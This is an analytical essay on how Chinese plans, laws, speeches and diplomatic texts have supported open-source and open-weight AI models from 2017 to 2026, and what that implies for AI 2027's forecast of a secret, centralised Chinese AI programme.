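# Chinese government support for open-source AI models, and what it implies for AI 2027's forecast of a secret state programme

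## Open weights and how Beijing states policy

Chinese companies publish many of their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as files that anyone can download. The practice drew worldwide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Official Chinese texts have encouraged open source since at least 2017, and officials now apply the term to AI models too. These texts range from five-year plans that the legislature passes to single lines in speeches, and they differ a good deal in what they require and of whom.

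*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecasts that China's leadership will merge the country's AI laboratories into one secret, centrally directed programme with pooled computing power. Official support for open models is evidence against that forecast, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the support commits anyone to do.

### What a download allows

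A language model processes text through a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers that govern them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the weights as the place where a model holds what it learned in training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its weights can be copied for almost nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online eleven days later. That day, the developer Willison (2026) counted seven providers already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price.

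Most people use AI through a hosted service, which runs the model on a company's computers. The company can log a request, refuse it, close the user's account, or change the model at any time. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the company, on their own machines and offline, so medical or legal records never leave the building. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance in a language that the developer neglected. Some companies that don't release their weights sell fine-tuning, but only on their own computers and terms. Researchers with the weights can also study the model's internal workings, which a hosted service seldom permits.

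Users can also retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer will probably never know. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this lack of visibility first among the misuse risks. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, helped write the framework. They add that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards. But running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

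A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, judges that this would hinder many casual users. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A company can also fix a closed model once for everybody, while the publisher of an open one can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. A government that wants to keep a model at home therefore has to act before the release, because later decisions can affect only future models.

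### Open weights and open source

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code under a licence with few conditions. Most developers who publish an AI model's weights keep its training data and training code private. Such models are called open-weight. Outsiders can use and alter them but cannot rebuild them from scratch or check what went into them.

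Licences differ as well. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source. At the more open end, the research project BigScience released its model BLOOM with data and code, though with some restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation have each published a definition of open AI, and Tse and colleagues read both as treating openness as a matter of degree.

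Chinese officials rarely distinguish open weights from open source. Their standard phrase is "open source and openness" (开源开放), which predates today's language models and covers more than the release of weights. A plan that encourages open source may refer to shared software tools, downloadable models, or both.

### From Party proposals to ministry rules

The Chinese policy documents that officials take most seriously contain few commands to companies. Those with the legal force to stop a company from releasing a product carry much less political authority.

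The highest-ranking policy statements are the proposals (建议) that the Communist Party's Central Committee issues ahead of each Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document. The proposals are not law, but the National Development Planning Law (full text in Hubei Daily, 2026) leaves the State Council, China's cabinet, little room to depart from them. Under Article 7, the State Council drafts the plan on the basis of the proposals. The Party leadership then reviews the draft before the legislature sees it, and any later amendment needs the Party's consent first. Li (2026), in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the bill, says the aim is to turn the Party's positions into the will of the state through legal procedure.

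The plan is titled an "outline" (纲要), which misleads foreign readers. The government has used that word for the longest and most authoritative versions of its plans, according to a translator's note to CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021). China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the outline for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. It passed the Planning Law at the same sitting, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The law put into statute a planning routine that began in 1953.

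The law's duties fall on officials. Every ministry and region must work out its own measures for carrying out the plan, and provinces must send their draft plans to the national planning department so that the provincial and national plans fit together. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Superiors also judge ministries and provinces partly on how well they carry out the plan. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) interprets these rules as a transfer of discretion from ministries and localities to the centre. It adds that procedures for settling conflicts between departments are still being developed, and that the standards for holding officials to account over unauthorised changes lack detail.

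The law mostly provides for companies to be consulted and guided. No article sets a penalty for a firm that ignores the plan, but firms respond to it because it shows where subsidies and official goodwill are likely to go. Under Article 23, the State Council breaks the plan's main numerical indicators into yearly targets. A line that only encourages something has no number to break down, so officials can honour it with a large programme or with very little.

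State Council Opinions (意见) rank below the plan. The cabinet chose this form in August 2025 for its AI+ initiative, a policy of spreading AI through the economy and society. The 2012 *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions* (Chinese text hosted by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China) define an opinion as a document that offers views on an important question and ways of handling it, whereas a notice (通知) can pass on matters that lower offices must carry out. The State Council outranks every ministry and provincial government, so in practice they treat its Opinions as instructions and write their own implementation plans.

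A set of Opinions has a weaker hold on companies. *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice from the General Office of the State Council on drafting administrative documents, forbids officials to create licences or penalties through any document that ranks below formal regulations, orders, decisions and rules. Read literally, this allows a set of Opinions to steer money towards open models, but the Opinions cannot by themselves make a laboratory publish its weights or apply for permission.

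Ministries can do more to a company, but only with backing from above. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that they and some other central agencies may issue binding departmental rules (部门规章). A ministry's rule may add to a company's duties or cut its rights only on the basis of a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. This limit dates from the 2015 amendment of the Legislation Law, which governs how laws and rules are made, and the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017) repeated it in the procedure for drafting ministry rules. Ministries also use announcements (公告) to tell the public at home and abroad about important or statutory matters, and these too draw their force from the law behind them.

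The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), with the Ministry of Science and Technology, controls technology exports through an official catalogue of technologies that may not leave China or may leave only with a licence. A company breaks the law if it disregards the catalogue, but not if it disregards a line in a Five-Year Plan. A draft that a ministry publishes for comment is not yet binding. Under the 2012 regulations, a ministry cannot give orders to a provincial government, only to the matching department under it, and ministries that share responsibility for a subject must agree before any of them sends instructions down.

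The formal ranking leaves out informal pressure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes it as certain that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". The other means, such as a word from an official in a private meeting, may leave no document. A published record can therefore show what Beijing encourages more reliably than what it has quietly discouraged.

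### Speeches and diplomatic texts

The 2012 regulations list fifteen kinds of official document, and a leader's speech is not one of them. A speech by Xi Jinping creates no legal duty, but it can change what the bureaucracy does faster than a ministry rule can. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, writes that people throughout the bureaucracy quote Xi's words to advance their own projects, in regulatory disputes and in applications for large grants. They can do so because the words are often vague enough to suit several sides. Officials therefore learn from a speech what is safe to propose, and concrete policy follows later if someone proposes it.

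Diplomatic documents address other governments. They include Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Neither obliges a Chinese company to do anything. Of the six kinds of text, diplomatic documents are the weakest guide to domestic policy, since praise for openness is easy to give and appeals to developing countries that want the technology. Still, wording from one kind of text can reappear in another. Sheehan traces the demand that AI always remain under human control to a 2021 text by an expert committee advising the science ministry. The demand appeared in Xi's Initiative two years later and has recurred in Chinese documents since.

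### How to read "encourage open source"

Because so much of this language is formulaic, specialists look for small changes in it. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that the world should "encourage open source" (Xinhua, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). The 2023 Initiative had contained a very similar line, and Sheehan concluded from the repetition that the existing policy stood. The brevity gave him some pause, because he would have expected a leadership that had fully settled on open models to say more in a speech that courted foreign partners.

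The line came under the first of Xi's four points, on openness and innovation. In the second, he called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster links the two points to Xi's 2014 formula that development and security depend on each other, and so reads the endorsement as conditional.

Chinese speeches about trade and investment often use "openness" on its own, so a future text that kept "openness" but dropped "open source" would probably mean a retreat, even though it would look almost the same in English. A change of verb could also matter, since "encourage" leaves the decision with the company and "regulate" would not. These readings are educated guesses. Some observers took the same line in Xi's speech as proof that China was strengthening its commitment to open weights, and Sheehan called his own notes a first draft.

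### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from enemies). Official translators switch between the two, and Sheehan finds no consistent logic in their choices. For example, the official English version of Xi's speech has "line of security", but Sheehan would translate the Chinese phrase as "safety bottom-line". An English reader can easily mistake a remark about dangerous AI for one about national defence, or the other way round.

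Both terms in "secure and controllable" (安全可控), the standard condition on Chinese AI development, are ambiguous. In the 2010s, by Sheehan's account, "controllable" referred loosely to the state's control over the technology the country relied on. From the early 2020s some texts explicitly mentioned humanity losing control of AI, and officials now also use the word for industrial systems that must not go wrong. If a ministry restricts open models on grounds of 安全, which can mean safety or security, its reason might be that a model is useful for making weapons, or that it wants to keep know-how from foreign rivals. Only the second reason would resemble the secrecy in *AI 2027*. The details of a measure are a better guide to its purpose than its vocabulary. China's first technical document on "emergency response" for generative AI dealt mainly with what Chinese regulators call content risks,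 though its title could suggest plans for a runaway system.

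## Open source in Chinese plans before DeepSeek, 2017 to 2024

The State Council made "open source and openness" (开源开放) a principle of Chinese AI policy in July 2017, when it released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Webster traces the official wording to this plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council sent the plan to every province and ministry as a notice, which officials, but not companies, had to act on.

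### What the 2017 plan meant by open source

The plan has four basic principles. The first three concern technological leadership, the systematic organisation of research and a leading role for the market. The last is open source and openness, which the Chinese text covers in only three sentences. The first sentence, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), promotes "the concept of open-source sharing" and joint innovation by companies, universities and research institutes. The second calls for the armed forces and civilian developers to share resources and use each other's research results. The third covers participation in AI research and governance worldwide.

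The openness the drafters had in mind was partly openness between Chinese institutions that normally kept to themselves. A laboratory can share its work with the army without publishing anything, so this kind of openness was compatible with keeping the results from foreigners.

In the plan's detailed provisions, "open source" mostly refers to tools. The State Council wanted open-source hardware and software platforms, including a common computing framework for several kinds of AI. It also wanted leading companies to build software platforms that smaller AI firms could use. A new national research project was to share basic theory and general-purpose technology, and other state science programmes were to share their results. The State Council also called for open-sourcing general software and technology platforms, and in the next sentence told operators of such platforms to share them between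 military and civilian users.

The plan does not mention publishing trained models. It lists natural language processing last of eight key technologies, after virtual reality and computing chips. Webster points out that the drafters could not have known what would come of a Google paper that had only just appeared, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In 2017 most AI systems did one job, such as recognising speech or faces, and developers most needed to share frameworks, the software toolkits in which they built and trained their models.

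The best-known AI frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. *China's Open-Source Tech Development* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) describes how Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei released competing frameworks. Baidu's PaddlePaddle reportedly had more than 1.9 million developers by 2021. But the American frameworks have kept their lead. A 2026 China Policy analysis of how Beijing organises open source puts TensorFlow and PyTorch together at 64 per cent of usage among Chinese developers, and PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore at about 11 per cent each.

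The science ministry carried out another part of the plan through "open innovation platforms", which companies run for other developers. According to CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work*, the builders included Baidu, Tencent and the image-recognition company Megvii, and ten new platforms started in late August 2019. Each served one field, such as speech recognition or smart homes. The word "open" committed the companies to rather little, because a company can open a platform to outsiders and still keep the underlying technology to itself.

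The 2017 plan offers some support for both sides of the argument over *AI 2027*. Its principle on the market leaves the choice of technical route to companies. Its principle on organising research cites the socialist system's ability to concentrate its forces on major undertakings, and a later passage calls for more study of what AI means for national security and the protection of secrets. The State Council did not have to choose between these approaches in 2017, because the tools that China most wanted to share were foreign and already public.

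### The fear of being cut off

Chinese officials supported open source long before they applied the idea to AI. Arcesati and Meinhardt start with a government-funded project in 1999 to replace Microsoft Windows with a Chinese version of Linux, the open-source operating system. In December 2014, industry ministry officials were promoting OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, to state-owned companies. In 2016, a State Council plan for information technology encouraged research units devoted to open source. Open source appealed to officials because a company that can read and copy the code depends less on a foreign seller, and because American export controls exempted open-source technology.

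From 2019 that exemption looked less dependable. In May 2019, Huawei lost its licence to use Google's version of Android. In July, Chinese developers learned that people in Iran, which was under American sanctions, had lost access to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. In June 2020, students at Chinese universities that Washington had blacklisted for military ties could no longer use MATLAB, a commercial programming language.

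GitHub's was the most awkward of these cases for a policy built on open source. An open licence lets anyone use the code, but the site that stores it still has to obey American law. Wang Xiaodong, a department head at China's National Information Centre, made this argument in a 2021 article that the country's main planning agency reposted. According to China Policy's summary, he argued that sanctions could cut Chinese users off from updates overnight.

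The industry ministry backed two institutions in the summer of 2020. One was the OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit that began work in June and whose founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It holds the intellectual property of open-source projects as a neutral party and helps the projects grow. According to China Policy, a firm such as Huawei would hand a project over because companies and government offices hesitate to build on software that a single firm controls, and worry less once a foundation is in charge. OpenAtom now hosts the open-source base of HarmonyOS, Huawei's replacement for Android.

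The other institution was Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site that dates from 2013. In July 2020 the ministry picked it to build a domestic alternative to GitHub, and the South China Morning Post called this alternative the country's "plan B". Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source* described the choice as anointing a national champion, and Sixth Tone's *Chinese Government Touts Homegrown Alternative to GitHub* linked it to a wider push for self-reliance. Gitee had over 5 million registered members in 2021, when GitHub had more than 56 million. China Policy's recent figures are around 14 million for Gitee and 150 million for GitHub. Beijing still encourages developers to use GitHub, both for what they can take from it and for the influence they gain by contributing, and keeps Gitee as a backup.

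The legislature approved the 14th Five-Year Plan in March 2021, while these worries were fresh. In CSET's translation, the plan supports open-source communities and commits to better legal and intellectual property rules for them. It encourages companies to open up "software source code, hardware designs, and application services", a list that does not include trained models. Arcesati and Meinhardt note that the plan also encourages open-source algorithms as part of AI innovation. But its entry on the AI industry covers datasets, smart products and an open platform, and does not call for publishing models.

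Later that year, the industry ministry's software plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target of two or three open-source communities with international influence and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025. The ministry warned that China's software supply chain was fragile and might break. It promised more support for foundations and code-hosting sites, and it wanted open-source licences that fit Chinese law. It also wanted leading companies to start projects in about seven fields, including AI. None of these targets required a company to give away its best model.

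Chinese researchers explicitly linked open source with self-reliance. Long, Wang and colleagues (2021), writing in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called an open-source innovation system an important route to technological independence. China expected to lose access to foreign software, and open source offered code that nobody could take back.

Arcesati and Meinhardt saw a conflict between the policy of encouraging open source and the state's wish to control information. The government blocked GitHub for a time in 2013 over a plug-in that helped people buy train tickets, and censors later disliked the site's use as an archive for forbidden writing about Covid-19. In 2022 Gitee, a Chinese host, took public projects offline while it reviewed all the code on its site. Officials can pressure a Chinese host but can't control copies kept abroad, and one critic told the *South China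 Morning Post* that coders could simply publish elsewhere (*Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*).

### One line in a diplomatic text

In October 2023 open source became part of what China was offering other countries. A single line in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the forerunner of the line on open source in his 2026 speech, calls on countries to share their knowledge of AI and make the technology open source. The Initiative also criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and Sheehan thinks the point was to contrast China with the United States. The United States had imposed controls on advanced chips a year earlier. China had worried in 2020 about losing access to foreign technology, and it now presented itself as the power that would not cut off other countries' access.

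Two documents built on the Initiative in 2024: a China-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, and China's own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Both mainly concern help for developing countries, which downloadable models are well suited to provide. But Sheehan suspects that China will follow through on these promises less than it did with the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, because the economy has slowed and the government has less money.

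### Binding rules for services

In July 2023, three months before Xi's Initiative, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued binding rules for companies, the interim measures on generative AI services. They took effect that August. One article commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", in Webster's translation. This standard formula had already appeared in the industry ministry's 2021 software plan, under the heading "secure and controllable, open and cooperative".

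In practice, the security half means that a company must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. China Policy counts 748 services filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, so about 300 had been filed by the end of 2024.

These duties probably do not apply to a developer who only publishes weights. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI but don't offer it as a service to the public in mainland China. Someone who uploads a model and runs no chatbot fits that description. The duties then fall on whoever builds a public service with the model. Selling access through an API, however, counts as providing a service. The measures don't mention weights, so this is an interpretation of their scope, and the regulator could take a stricter view.

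The gap is smaller than it looks, because most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China and have to get a model through the regulator's process to do so. Webster observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so a foreign user who downloads one gets some of the effects of Chinese content rules. But the process checks services for Chinese users. It was not designed to assess whether a model would be dangerous if someone abroad retrained it, or whether the weights contained know-how that China would rather keep.

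### What the scholars' drafts proposed

Legal scholars were more specific about open source than the government was. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and had revised it several times by 2025. The 2024 version would exempt people from liability for giving away open-source components for AI development if they clearly stated what the components did and what risks they carried. Someone who gave away a complete AI system, which is what an open-weight release usually amounts to, could get reduced liability or none, but would first have to prove that proper safety management was in place.

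Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argued for a similar approach in June 2025. According to China Policy, Fu proposed lighter rules for open-source AI than for closed models, graded by risk, with responsibility divided among developers, deployers, platforms and users. Fu argued that outside scrutiny finds flaws faster and is itself a form of control. This is plausible for code, which many people can read and repair, but weaker for weights, which nobody can repair for all users at once. Alibaba also gains from light rules because it publishes weights itself.

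These drafts are expert proposals, not government policy. The academy is a state institution, but its scholars cannot make law, and by the end of 2024 the government had not submitted an AI law to the legislature. The drafts are useful mainly as a record of what well-connected experts thought Beijing might accept. They proposed legal protection for open release, and none of the provisions described here would have required developers to get permission for each release.

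### Model weights at the end of 2024

By then Beijing had committed to open source as a way of building software and had spent seven years creating institutions for it. Its documents left companies to decide whether to publish their models. Alibaba started releasing the weights of its Qwen models in August 2023, the month the generative AI measures took effect, and other Chinese developers were also releasing theirs.

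No major plan had addressed whether the earlier encouragement of open source covered the most capable models. The plans of 2017 and 2021 favoured open source largely because China used other people's code and feared losing access to it. A country in that position gains from openness almost regardless of what it publishes in return. That changes once its own models are worth copying, because publishing them gives foreign rivals something they may not have. Support for open source before 2025 shows what China's leaders wanted while they were behind, so it is fairly weak evidence against a future secret programme.

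Officials may have seen no reason to decide. Webster thinks many of them, like most people abroad, believed Chinese AI was further behind than it was, until DeepSeek's release in January 2025 suggested otherwise.

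## DeepSeek's release and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, January to July 2025

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. That afternoon its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions there on the draft Government Work Report, the cabinet's yearly report to the legislature. The newsletter Geopolitechs lists Liang as the only participant from a company that builds large language models. The other speakers included a world champion gymnast, two bank executives and two robotics experts.

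No public evidence suggests that officials had a hand in the release, despite its timing. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang founded in 2015 and that once managed more than 100 billion yuan. Geopolitechs reported that the company was short of the processors it needed for larger models, which would be odd for a favoured state project. Officials presumably chose the meeting's guests before R1 came out, so they must have known of DeepSeek's earlier work. But ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) describes a company that had attracted little notice at home until then. The global sell-off in technology shares that made DeepSeek famous came about a week after the meeting.

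### What DeepSeek gave away

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed as well as o1, a reasoning model whose full version OpenAI had released about a month earlier without its weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, a method called distillation, and invited others to distil R1 too, including for commercial products.

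DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", and Chinese officials soon used similar words. By the stricter definition of open source, R1 is an open-weight model. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a database that grades the openness of AI models, records that the company did not disclose the training data. Outsiders know only that the underlying model was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese and English text.

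### How the leadership received Liang

State television's account of the premier's meeting does not mention open source. Li Qiang spoke about fiscal policy, reform and new sources of growth, and the broadcaster did not report what Liang told him. A news profile published a week later, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (Fidelity), remarked on how young Liang looked among the grey-haired academics and officials. He had given only two media interviews, so many people saw him for the first time in the footage.

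On 17 February Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Liang. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called DeepSeek the "latest rising AI star". Liang was not among the six entrepreneurs who addressed Xi, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Those six came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, a chip company, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi. Xi promised private companies fair competition, better access to finance and protection of their legal rights, and asked their owners to be patriotic. Xinhua's account does not mention open source or AI.

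Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) called the meeting a symbolic end to the government's crackdown on technology companies. Liang's seat there therefore shows that the leadership approved of a successful private company. He would probably have got it with a closed model too, since none of Xi's promises concerned how companies release their products.

Both meetings are mild evidence against the early steps of *AI 2027*'s forecast. The leadership had just discovered an unusually good private laboratory, and it publicly reassured private owners. But meeting the premier and the president also makes a founder easier to reach with a quiet request, which outsiders might not hear about. A year later, the premier invited another developer that publishes weights. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* reports that Yan Junjie of MiniMax attended the January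 2026 meeting.

### Praise for openness, and a Work Report that left it out

On 4 March, six weeks after the release, Lou Qinjian, the spokesman for that year's session of the National People's Congress, explicitly praised DeepSeek's openness at a press conference. He said its open-source approach had spread AI around the world and contributed "Chinese wisdom", according to Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity in China's tech* (2025). *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025) reports that Lou also said such companies had proved an open and sharing approach to be the right choice.

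Lou was answering a question about DeepSeek's popularity and the concerns that had come with it. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) reports the rest of his reply, in which he said that China protected data according to law and opposed stretching the idea of national security or politicising technology. Openness helps that argument because someone who runs R1 on their own computers sends no data to China, although someone who uses DeepSeek's app may. So the praise began partly as a defence of a Chinese product against foreign suspicion.

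The next day Li Qiang delivered the *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2025), on which Liang had been consulted. It continues the AI+ initiative, promises support for "the extensive application of large-scale AI models", and lists smart cars, AI phones and computers, and robots among the products to develop. It does not mention open source. According to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* (2025), Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the team that drafted the report, said afterwards that the priorities were AI in industry, farming and services, with models built for specialised uses, and AI-powered devices.

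The omission probably doesn't mean the government disapproved. A draft was already circulating on the day R1 came out, and the drafters cared more about who would use AI than about how developers would release it. Downloadable models also help spread AI use, because a factory or hospital can adapt one cheaply. Still, the Work Report outranks anything a spokesman says, and the government could easily have included open models in it if they were already national policy.

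Li's call to use the "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies was closer to the scenario in *AI 2027*. It was a newer version of the idea of concentrating forces in the State Council's 2017 plan. The same passage gives leading companies a role in national research decisions and lets them take on major state projects. That sounds more like commissioning work from companies than merging them, though the wording would allow closer control.

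*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by AI Safety in China, compared three years of Work Reports and found that open source first appeared in 2026. An investor interviewed in Jiemian's *China's 'two sessions'* (2026) said that Chinese developers had first adopted open source from the bottom up, to catch up with the leaders, and that its inclusion in the report then made it a national priority.

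American accounts sometimes overlook that the official endorsements came after R1's release. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a country that "has organized around open development" with sustained state support. The Chinese state had supported AI for years, and by 2026 it was supporting open models too, but a hedge-fund owner made the decision to publish R1 in January 2025. The release is therefore poor evidence of what the state wanted. The endorsements are better evidence, because officials could have kept quiet or warned other companies against giving away their best work, and there is no public sign that they did either.

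### What the Action Plan says about openness

By the summer, openness had become a theme of Chinese diplomacy. The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai opened on 26 July 2025 with the release of the thirteen-clause *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, official English text).

The Action Plan's preamble lists six principles, and open cooperation comes last, after respect for national sovereignty and after safety and controllability. The English preamble calls AI "an international public good", one that everyone should be able to benefit from. The Chinese original is more cautious, saying that AI "can also serve" as such a good, in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism. Clause 2 calls for a spirit of openness and sharing and fewer technology barriers. Coming from China, that is also a complaint about American limits on advanced chip sales.

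The plan uses the term "open-source" only in clause 5, on building an open and innovative ecosystem. The clause calls for cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable open-source platforms", which could mean sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Given the earlier worries about losing access to GitHub, "reliable" may mean that no foreign government can block a site's users. The plan does not name a site or suggest who should run one.

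The plan next calls for open sharing of "basic resources", which would lower the cost of entry and avoid wasteful duplicate investment. The term could cover published models, but also datasets, software tools or computing power. Avoiding duplication is a sensible reason to share, but a planner could equally use it to justify merging rival laboratories.

The clause next calls for an "open-source compliance system", again without detail. In software, compliance mostly means following licence terms and respecting other people's intellectual property. A clear system would help a company that builds on someone else's model know whether it may sell the result. Compliance could also include checks that a developer must pass before publishing. The clause then calls for guidelines for open-source communities. These are "technical safety guidelines" in the official English and "technical security guidelines"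 in Sinocism's version, because 安全 can mean either safety or security. Safety guidelines might cover models that help people do harm, while security guidelines might cover tampered code.

The clause is more concrete about documents, and calls for developers to share technical and API documentation. API documentation tells programmers how to write requests from one program to another. Companies that keep their weights secret publish it too, because customers could not use their services otherwise. Technical documentation might reveal more, such as how a developer trained a model, or it might be an ordinary user manual. A closed laboratory could comply with most of this passage without changing much.

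The plan does not mention model weights. Clause 12 calls for leading AI countries to help poorer ones in specific ways, including joint laboratories, training courses, shared datasets and infrastructure. It does not list downloadable models, although these were by then the most valuable thing Chinese companies were sharing with the world.

### The limit to "non-sensitive" resources

Clause 5 limits what should be shared by calling, at its end, for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". Sinocism's translation has "non-sensitive technical resources", so the limit is not a translation error in the official English version.

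The plan does not define "sensitive" or specify who decides. Since respect for sovereignty is one of its principles, each government would presumably decide for itself. China already had an export catalogue it could use for this. The clause would almost certainly not cover military research or anything the catalogue restricts, and it probably would not cover chip-making methods. A frontier model's weights are a harder case. Officials might count them as sensitive if the model were good at breaking into computer networks, or if the weights gave foreign rivals a technique they lacked.

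The wording leaves some room for a more generous reading, because the limit is attached to the last phrase of the clause and not to the earlier call to share basic resources. Someone could argue that published models are basic resources and that the limit covers only unusual technology. The plan has no legal force, so no court or committee will have to choose between the readings.

The limit removes most of the clause's value as evidence about *AI 2027*'s forecast. A secret national programme would produce the kind of technology that governments call sensitive, so China could run one without violating the plan while its companies kept publishing older or weaker models.

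Clause 10, on safety, adds another possible basis for restrictions. It proposes managing AI by category and tier, so that riskier systems face stricter rules, and tracing how people use AI services. Tracing works for hosted services but not for downloaded weights, which the clause does not address. The clause also calls for "timely" risk assessment but does not specify whether that means before release.

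The evening before, a group of scientists had made more specific recommendations in the Shanghai Consensus, which Geopolitechs (2025) summarises. It came out of a meeting that included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The scientists wanted developers to test frontier models thoroughly before deploying them, with outside assessors, and to tell the authorities if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help amateurs make biological weapons. Open-weight developers would have to do this before publishing a model, which the Action Plan does not require.

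### Whom the plan binds

The Action Plan is not legally binding on anyone, including China. It calls on "all parties" to act, and most of its sentences begin with "we need to", without defining "we". It sets no deadlines, budgets or reporting duties.

Even the Action Plan's authorship is vague. The foreign ministry's page presents it as a publication of the conference. Zhang and Chen (2025) reported in the state-run Global Times that China had issued it. China Daily (2025) described it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the official text lists no partners or signatories.

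Liang Zheng, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that the plan covered open source within China's own ecosystem as well as cooperation abroad. The text supports this in that "all parties" includes China. But the plan gives no instructions to any Chinese ministry, and a ministry that wanted to act on clause 5 would have needed to cite a domestic document.

Chinese missions helped to spread the message by circulating the plan, and the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf posted its *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025) four days after the launch. The conference also launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative. According to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the initiative presents open source as a way to bridge digital divides and stresses respect for intellectual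 property. A more practical follow-up came in July 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning agency) and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation that included open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Chinese institutions have come to treat companies' model releases as part of a national effort. A Fudan University report by Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, counts open-source models among the international public goods that China provides under the Action Plan. It lists DeepSeek-R1 among China's contributions to global cooperation, although R1 came out six months before the plan. Its more substantial examples include a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips and a national laboratory there that has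 adapted models from Z.AI. The report shows that foreigners use Chinese open models and that Beijing likes to take credit for it, but not that the plan caused any release.

### Li Qiang's speech

Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference on the day the plan came out. According to the English version of the official summary published by Geopolitechs, he suggested spreading the benefits of existing AI, cooperating on new breakthroughs, and governing the technology together. On the second point, he said China was ready to work with other countries on technical breakthroughs and "increase open-source efforts".

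That is a little stronger than the line in Xi's 2023 Initiative, which called on countries in general to make the technology open source. Li said China itself would contribute, but not what it would release or whether the state or companies would do it. Under the first suggestion, he offered to share China's experience and "technological products", a phrase that includes things China sells.

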